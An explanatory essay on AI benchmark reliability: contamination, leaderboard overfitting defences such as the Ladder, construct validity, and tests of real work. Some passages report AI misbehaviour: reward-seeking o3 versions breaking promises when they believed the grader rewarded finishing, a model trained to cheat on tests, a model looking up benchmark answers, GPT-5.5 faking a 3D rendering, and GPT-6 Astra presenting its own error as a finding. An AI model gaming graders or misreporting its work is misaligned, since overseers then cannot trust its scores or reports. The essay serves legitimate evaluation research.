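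In January 2025, critics complained that many of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch AI's benchmark did not know that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. It apologised for not negotiating harder for openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding a further set from OpenAI to check the results.

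No evidence emerged in the dispute that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from access to problems without training on them. It can choose training material that resembles them, or compare several versions of a model and release the one that scores highest, while outsiders see only the final score.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI's comparison, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%. Vellum adds Epoch AI's note that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

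If only OpenAI has access, Anthropic scored nearly 88% without it, so a high score does not require access. Access could still explain part of OpenAI's ten-point lead. The three scores match solving 40, 36 and 30 of 41 problems, so the lead may be four problems. Separate scores for the problems OpenAI has and has not seen would be more informative, but with so few problems, even a large difference between them would be uncertain.

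### Using items newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest sites and records when each appeared, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after a model's training ended. The scores of DeepSeek's coding models fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, which suggested that the models had trained on older ones. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as mathematics contests and news articles, and removes old ones.

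ArXivMath tries to keep its questions out of training data by drawing them from new mathematics research. Every month, its maintainers turn results from the summaries of new papers into questions with a single checkable answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the 49 questions from June 2026, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Claude Mythos 5.1's training data also runs to June 2026, so it may have included some of the papers, and Anthropic did not check.

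The example shows that items in refreshed tests soon become old, often before the next model comes out, and that each new batch tends to be small. The lead of 4.6 points amounts to little more than two questions out of 49. Batches may also differ in difficulty, so a rise in scores from one month to the next does not necessarily mean that models have improved.

Evaluators can write tasks from scratch instead of adapting public material, as they did for the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. The model then can't have seen an existing solution, at least until the tasks circulate, but the verifier is no more accurate. When Anthropic examined failed attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, it found some valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected.

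### How scores reveal a secret test

Even when no one sees the questions, published scores reveal information about the answers. Suppose a company can submit answers to a secret test of 500 yes-or-no questions and see its exact score each time. It submits one set of answers, then changes the first answer and submits again. The score rises by 0.2 points if the new answer is right and falls by 0.2 points if the old one was. Repeating this for every question gives the company the full answer key after 501 submissions.

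Rounding the scores prevents this trick, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes another that can survive some rounding. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. The kept sets are right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 61%, though the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

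Developers of language models submit models rather than lists of answers, but they can get a similar advantage by choosing among versions. In the earlier example of twenty equally able models, the highest scorer would look about seven points better than it was. This would happen even with a secret test, because developers need only the scores to pick the highest-scoring version.

Developers can also test the same model repeatedly under different conditions and report the best result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that this is very quick to do and good for marketing. They were responding to questions about GPT-6 Astra's scores, but the article does not establish that OpenAI did this. The cost of testing limits this practice somewhat, at least for long tasks. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern set of agent benchmarks can cost more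 than $100,000.

Statistics has a simple way to allow for many submissions if the team chooses them all in advance. For k models and n test items, the chance that any measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 20 models, 2,000 items and ε = 0.05, the chance is at most 0.2%. But the formula assumes the models do not depend on the test, so it no longer applies if the team uses each score to decide what to try next, as developers normally do.

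### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a way to publish scores while revealing much less. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as two percentage points.
2. For each submission, the organiser privately computes the score on the secret test.
3. If this score beats the best published score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it as the new best.
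4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score and reveals nothing else.

With a margin of two points, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Score on the secret test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 60% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 60% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 64% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 64% |
| 6 | 66.3% | 66% |

The team cannot tell whether its second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse, so it cannot build on small differences that may be due to chance. From 60%, the published score can rise at most twenty times, however many submissions the team makes. Blum and Hardt's proof uses this limit. With few rises, there are few possible histories of published scores, and so a limited number of ways the team could have adapted its models to the test.

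The guarantee concerns the difference between the published best score and the true score of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this error is very likely to be no more than a constant times

(log k / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. With ordinary published scores, an attacker can produce an error that grows in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary error by ten, but the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

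The guarantee is weaker for a benchmark of ordinary size. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the theorem rules out only errors of more than about 40 points, even with the best choice of margin. The method seems to do much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tried the random-answer attack on a test with 4,000 items. The attack greatly inflated the score under the usual rules of Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, but under the Ladder the error stayed within the range expected from luck.

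Ordinary competitors seem to overfit to a test far less than an attacker does. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, because the competitors had done little overfitting. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last are already following something like the Ladder.

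The experiments used a version that sets the margin automatically. A new submission has to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. This margin grows as the two models get different results on more items, because chance can then more easily put one ahead. If they differ on 50 of 500 items, the margin is about 1.4 points, and if they differ on 200, it is about 2.8 points.

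The Ladder is weaker if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of for each team, so that the method doesn't rely on teams being honest.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. A researcher works freely with one set of data, while a program controls access to a second, held-out set. When the researcher checks a result, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they agree closely, the program reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it reports the held-out result with some random noise added. For example, if a model scores 72% on the open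 set and 71% on the held-out set, the researcher learns only that the scores agree. If it scores 64% on the held-out set, the researcher might see 63% or 65%.

The noise keeps the reply from depending much on any single item. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the two sets disagree only a limited number of times. A public benchmark with a matching private set could use this method, but customers often wouldn't get an exact private score. Exact scores, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's two-decimal result for Claude Opus 4.6, are useful for comparing products.

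### Checking for contamination with new questions

If test items may have leaked into training anyway, an evaluator can write similar new questions and compare scores on the two sets. The best-known example is GSM1k (2024), for which Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with partial memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little sign of memorisation.

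A gap between scores on the old and new questions can appear even when no test items leaked into training. The new questions may be harder, or their wording may suit one model better than another. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores around 80%, a difference of up to three points could easily be due to chance.

Altering the questions can also fail to reveal memorisation. In Anthropic's test with altered chart questions, Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the altered versions, so the changes may have made the questions easier. Suppose the changes added four points to every model's score, while memorisation added three points to one model's score on the originals. That model would still score one point higher on the altered questions, and the evaluator would see no sign of memorisation. Comparing it with a model that had never seen the originals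 would reveal the memorisation, but such a model is hard to find for a public test.

A model's written working can suggest that it has memorised an answer. On one AIME problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made mistakes that led to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer to the problem, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

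Lambert cites Qwen models' improvement on some benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards as a more indirect sign of contamination. He thinks nothing else can explain it. That seems too strong, since training with random rewards might also reinforce a useful habit the model already had.

### What developers report about filtering

Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the company's filters in unusual detail, and its 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview refer back to that description. Besides searching for canary strings, Anthropic removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer items, it compared every run of 20 tokens and removed documents that shared more than 40% of these runs with a test. It then searched the remaining data by hand.

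These rules leave gaps. A web page with four exact questions passes the first filter. A copy with one changed token in every twenty passes the second, because it shares no run of 20 tokens with the original. Image filters have similar limits. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed training examples whose images matched those in a test, but the text of most chart questions remained in the data.

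Open training datasets can also contain test items. According to Lambert, the *Tulu 3* team found items from MATH, HumanEval and TruthfulQA in three popular ones. A company that trains on such a dataset may therefore train on test items without knowing it.

Filtering training data does not stop a model from looking up answers during the test. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocks sites known to discuss the benchmark and lets the model open only addresses that have appeared in its searches or on earlier pages. Another model then reviews the transcripts, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if it came from a source about the test. In 2026 Anthropic found that a model with web access had recognised BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, while taking it.

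Anthropic's published corrections are small. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic marked three more BrowseComp answers by Claude Opus 4.6 as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version of the test, it found 11 suspect answers, blocked the sources and ran those questions again. The agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly. This suggests that the known leaks had little effect on these scores, but the corrections don't account for any leaks that the detector missed.

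Developers reveal less about which benchmarks guide their training. Anthropic is fairly open about ARC-AGI. It trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as intended, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now identifies which of these OpenAI built after training. That rules out training on those exact tests, though not on similar ones. Reuel and Hardy complained to Fortune that the card gives almost no detail about another internal test, which checks for false statements by the model, and doesn't even give the number of items.

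### Practice on look-alikes

The main objection to all these protections is that they hide particular items but not the kind of task. Developers can still study the public examples, write thousands of similar tasks and train on those, even when the test set is private, a response to contamination that Lambert says they "can't cheat on". Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before it scored 94% on the private ones. The rules allowed this, since the foundation publishes the puzzles for practice, but the result doesn't show how the model would have done without that training. Giving every model equal practice before testing makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show how the models would do without practice either.

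A new contest or a secret test set doesn't protect against training on similar tasks if its own tasks follow a familiar pattern. Comparing scores on old and new questions won't reveal such training, because it helps equally with both.

Defenders of such training can reply that people learn in much the same way, and that training on varied enough tasks may amount to teaching the subject. A model that has learned from thousands of bugs in hundreds of unrelated projects, and can then fix bugs in projects it has never seen, has learned something useful about fixing bugs. It would be odd to call this cheating just because a benchmark also consists of bugs. The reply is weaker if every practice task comes from the same dozen projects as the test or is a public test item with altered details.

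Evaluators can measure how far the ability extends. In experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the gains from training shrank as the test problems became less like the practice problems. Scores also fell between versions of ARC-AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, but in the figures that Vellum reproduces, they scored only 7.8% and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games. The games may also be harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results suggest that a high score on secret puzzles of a known kind was a poor guide to performance on a new kind.

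The new format did not stay difficult for long. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3. Better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both could explain the jump, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

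## What a high score supports after optimisation

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 measures how well one model played one set of games. People who quote it usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the model reasons well in unfamiliar situations or would be worth paying for. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports such a conclusion, and they were debating it long before anyone tested a language model.

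### From a score to a claim about ability

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They considered qualities, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines, so a tester has nothing to check the score against directly. The tester can still predict what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, for example that scores rise before an exam, and check those predictions. Each successful prediction adds some support, and a failed one means that something is wrong with the test or the theory.

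Samuel Messick later described two ways a test can mislead. It may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a programming benchmark does if it doesn't test whether the code can be maintained. Or the score may depend on something other than that ability, such as having seen the official fix. In Michael Kane's argument-based approach, the tester writes down each step between the performance and the conclusion, then looks for evidence on the doubtful steps. On this view, the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

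Designers of AI benchmarks have been slow to take this up. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 16% included a statistical test for comparing models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies and lists construct validity among the recurring problems. Because the studies were chosen for setting out to criticise benchmarks, the review can't show what share of benchmarks is unsound.

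For a benchmark score, the chain of claims runs roughly like this:

1. The model passed these items.
2. It would pass similar items.
3. It has the ability in general.
4. It is useful at work that calls for the ability.

The kinds of optimisation described so far break this chain at different places:

| Optimisation | Where the chain first breaks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test items, or releasing the luckiest of many versions | From these items to similar ones | Memorised answers and luck don't carry over |
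| Exploiting the verifier | From similar items to the ability | The exploit works on any item with the same flaw |
| Practice on look-alike tasks | From similar items to the ability | The model may have learned only that kind of task |
| Training only on what a program can check | From the ability to usefulness | Work has parts that no program checks |

New items marked by the same verifier therefore expose memorisation but not hacking. If one step in the inference from a score to broader claims fails, the later claims lose that support but may still be true. A model that memorised half a benchmark could still be an excellent programmer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured a small Oracle Performance Gap, which suggests that after reinforcement learning, benchmark scores remain fairly sound evidence of performance on similar items.

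In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it. shash42 suggests that designers ask what a model trained on similar samples until it scored 90% would still be unable to do. One example is PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one chip to improve a small language model, and whose scores people read as a sign of progress towards AI that improves itself. The two best agents at the time of the post mostly looked for the written reasoning of a recent, stronger model and trained the small one to imitate it. A developer whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model to imitate, so the score is weak evidence of whether the agent could help that developer.

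### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Experiments can test the step from similar items to general ability directly, by training a model on one subject and examining it in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did this with two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million rollouts each, and then tested them on 18 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

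| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
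| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Both models improved on the mathematics benchmarks, except for a 0.2-point drop for Gemma on one of them. Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen gained on eight and Gemma on four, and on eight of the 14 their scores moved in opposite directions. So someone who knew exactly how a model was trained and how much its mathematics score rose could not have predicted whether its planning would get better or worse.

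Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, and some have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been trained as an assistant, so its large gain on CoQA may mostly mean that it learned to answer in the expected way. The way a model answers can also lower its score, as happened on a ToolUse task that required requesting five facts about axolotls from another program. The original model made the one correct request. The trained model made the same request but then generated a made-up reply and further requests, and the grader marked it wrong.

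Imitation training shows even more clearly why one high score should not be read as a sign of general ability. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger model, and this version scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, nearly twice the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and its IFEval score from 66.2% to 22.0%. It scored 0.0% on two other benchmarks, which looks more like a failure to give answers in a usable form than a complete loss of knowledge. The imitation-trained Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

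They then sampled 1,024 answers per problem to see whether the range of solvable problems had grown or shrunk:

| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma | 81.3% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
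| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

In mathematics, pass@1 rose every time while pass@1024 fell in five of the six comparisons, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so each fall amounts to just one or two problems. The gains were much larger on BoxNet, which the models rarely solved at first, although neither model's training included such puzzles. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its BoxNet pass@1024 further, to 67%.

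### Choosing a strategy

Cheng and colleagues think that a single process lies behind all these results. A model answers a problem by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies it chooses. In their notation, the chance of success on problem x is

R(x) = sum over valid strategies z of π(z | x) × R(x, z)

where π(z | x) is the chance that the model chooses strategy z, and R(x, z) is the chance that it then reaches the right answer.

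Under simplifying assumptions, training provably keeps the strategies with the most support from related training problems and removes the rest. The remaining strategies are used in the same proportions relative to each other as before. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of attempts, splits the problem into cases on 30%, and searches through every possibility on 20%. If algebra and cases have equal support in training and search has less, the model ends up using algebra on 62.5% of attempts, cases on 37.5%, and search on none.

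A test of ten new problems might have six that need algebra, three that need cases and one that needs a search. If the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, training raises its average pass@1 on this test from 41% to about 49%. But pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 90%, because the model can no longer solve the search problem. On a benchmark made up of search problems, the same training would lower pass@1 from 20% to zero.

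The process can also widen the range of problems the model solves. Suppose a problem can be solved only with a strategy that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is then about 10%. If training removes strategies that made up 90% of attempts, the rare one becomes ten times as common and pass@1024 rises to about 64%. The model has learned no new strategy, so a gain in pass@1024 does not settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

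As a check, a language model sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used a quick search through sorted values in eight answers and slower methods in the other eight. After training, all 16 used the quick search.

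However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers. The original model may already have had some of these strategies, since a strategy used 5% of the time will be absent from 16 answers 44% of the time. Others may be new. The theory can't be used to tell which, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. It shows that choosing among old strategies would be enough to produce the pattern of gains and losses, but it doesn't explain the axolotl failure very well, where the model chose the right action and then failed to stop.

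If training in mathematics helps where the same strategies work and hurts where they don't, a good score on a similar subject is weak evidence about a subject that calls for different methods, which needs its own test. The reliability of forecasts also depends on the subject. Curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the first 200 steps predicted mathematics scores well up to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing power, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

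### Scores and work

Most buyers care about the last step of the chain, to usefulness. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this step for SWE-bench Verified by asking the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the models' patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that maintainers would accept about 30% of the patches. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to criticism as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

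Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of tasks, drawn from its own work. In the first round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded models on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the round had six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench.

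Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task, so a grade of 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A verifier that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report was complete would probably have missed the mistake.

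In November, Epoch AI tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

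A 17-point gap on a handful of tasks calls for some caution. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to come from chance, but the true gap could easily be as small as 5 points or as large as 30.

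This may be partly because models that tie on the index have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A buyer can't tell from an average which model is better at their own mix of tasks.

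Tests of work don't all agree either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from areas such as finance, law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rate it as bad at software engineering. These results could both be right, because "useful at work" covers so many things that a single ranking may not exist.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

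FrontierCode is a programming benchmark designed to be closer to real software work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argued that models can already write correct code and that the question now is whether they can write good code. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's change, meaning accept it into the main version.

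Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria. A patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, and other patches receive a weighted score. Several criteria test thoroughness. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and a good programmer would notice and fix both.

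This addresses both of Messick's problems to some degree. The criteria cover parts of the job that ordinary tests leave out, and a model that has learned to satisfy a detailed specification gains less when the prompt leaves things unsaid. But the score still depends on a fixed list of criteria, and a developer can train on similar lists. Cognition also sells coding models that it ranks on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

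### Do rankings survive?

Moritz Hardt, who proposed the Ladder with Avrim Blum, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Part of his explanation for their success is that researchers mainly need a benchmark to show which of two methods is better. A benchmark can rank methods correctly even if every score is too high.

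The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Researchers had tuned their methods on the same public test for years before Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs in 2019, following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

Whether this carries over to language models depends on whether optimisation inflates all their scores similarly. Suppose model A truly solves 65% of a benchmark and model B 60%. If weak tests accept 30% of each model's wrong solutions, A scores 75.5% and B 72%, which is the right order. If the tests accept only 10% of A's wrong solutions but still 30% of B's, A scores 68.5% and B appears to be better. Hardt, with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, found a distortion of this kind between older and newer models in work on equal practice.

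FrontierCode allows a rough test, since Cognition ran eight models on both version 1.1 and the harder version 2.0:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Rank | FrontierCode 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
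| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 kept their order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.83. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, Cognition's own model. Absolute scores fell by 9 to 27 points. Hardt's claim therefore holds up fairly well here, but the ranking was a poor guide to how far apart the models were. GPT-6 Astra's lead over SWE-2 grew from about 3 points to 19.

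Rankings mean less when scores are close to the maximum. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in the command line. On version 2.1, SWE-2 came first with 92.8%, and only 4.5 points separated the top six. On version 4, which is harder, GPT-6 Astra came first with 57.9%, SWE-2 came fourth with 27.3%, and nearly 38 points separated the top six. Anyone who chose SWE-2 because it came first on version 2.1 would have greatly overestimated its performance on harder work.

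Rankings also don't help with some questions. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is accurate enough to use needs an absolute figure, because even the best of several models may be too inaccurate.

### Are the gains real and broad?

SWE-2's improvement from reinforcement learning carried over almost completely to harder tests, so the figures don't support the conclusion that training merely fitted it to the older benchmarks. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3, another company's model, further reinforcement learning. That training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on 2.0. On Terminal-Bench, it added 4.5 points on the easier version and 5.8 on the harder one. SWE-2 fell in the ranking because Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading models on the harder tests, and the training did not make up the difference.

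This supports the view that reinforcement learning on varied tasks produces real gains, at least within programming. Since Cognition makes both the model and FrontierCode, its training tasks may resemble the benchmark's more than another developer's would. This is less of a concern for Terminal-Bench, which Cognition didn't make.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and that the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. No answer key exists for an animation, so a developer can't raise this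 score just by training against one.

The rise can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the models also had better pretraining and tools. In the test, they had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work, but they still failed on most projects. GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, and a judge noticed only by opening the 3D file itself. But the progress was real for a buyer, who cares about what the whole system can do. Epoch AI saw similar progress on a small scale. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

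Cheng and colleagues' results fit this too. Training on mathematics alone raised some scores and lowered others. Adding a few thousand programming problems raised Qwen's scores in both mathematics and programming, but lowered its instruction-following score slightly further, to 56.7%. Broad training probably does give broad gains, but anyone who relies on a particular ability needs to check it separately.

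### Scores for conduct

Some tests measure how a model behaves, such as whether it keeps promises, refuses dangerous requests or stays within its instructions. Training for ability can change these results as a side effect. After training on mathematics, both of Cheng and colleagues' models did worse on two tests of refusing harmful requests, with Qwen falling from 74.0% to 66.3% on one of them. This is an ordinary trade-off, and a new test would reveal it. A harder problem arises if the model behaves well because the prompt looks like a test.

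*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it acts exactly like a model that cares about the developer's intention, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

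To separate the two, they changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on invented documents, written like ordinary web text. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the opposite. Both copies then faced the same situation, in which the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking it. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test.

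They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Someone who tested only the late version that believed it had an honest grader would have found that it kept its promises 91% of the time. That score would have been accurate for the test but a very poor guide to the model's behaviour under a different grader.

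The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between them. All the documents discuss honesty, which may have made the models more honest in general, and the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than it had before. But other results support the same conclusion. In 14 programming evaluations, Højmark and colleagues made the grader's preferences on details such as quotation marks conflict with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. When the conflict was between two other parties, the effect changed little during training, so the models were not simply becoming more obedient to documents.

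Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. This suggests that the reward hacking that inflates ability scores is linked to the sensitivity to graders that makes conduct scores hard to interpret. The evidence on o3 comes from one run, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the released model had safety training, so the percentages don't establish how the o3 that people used behaved.

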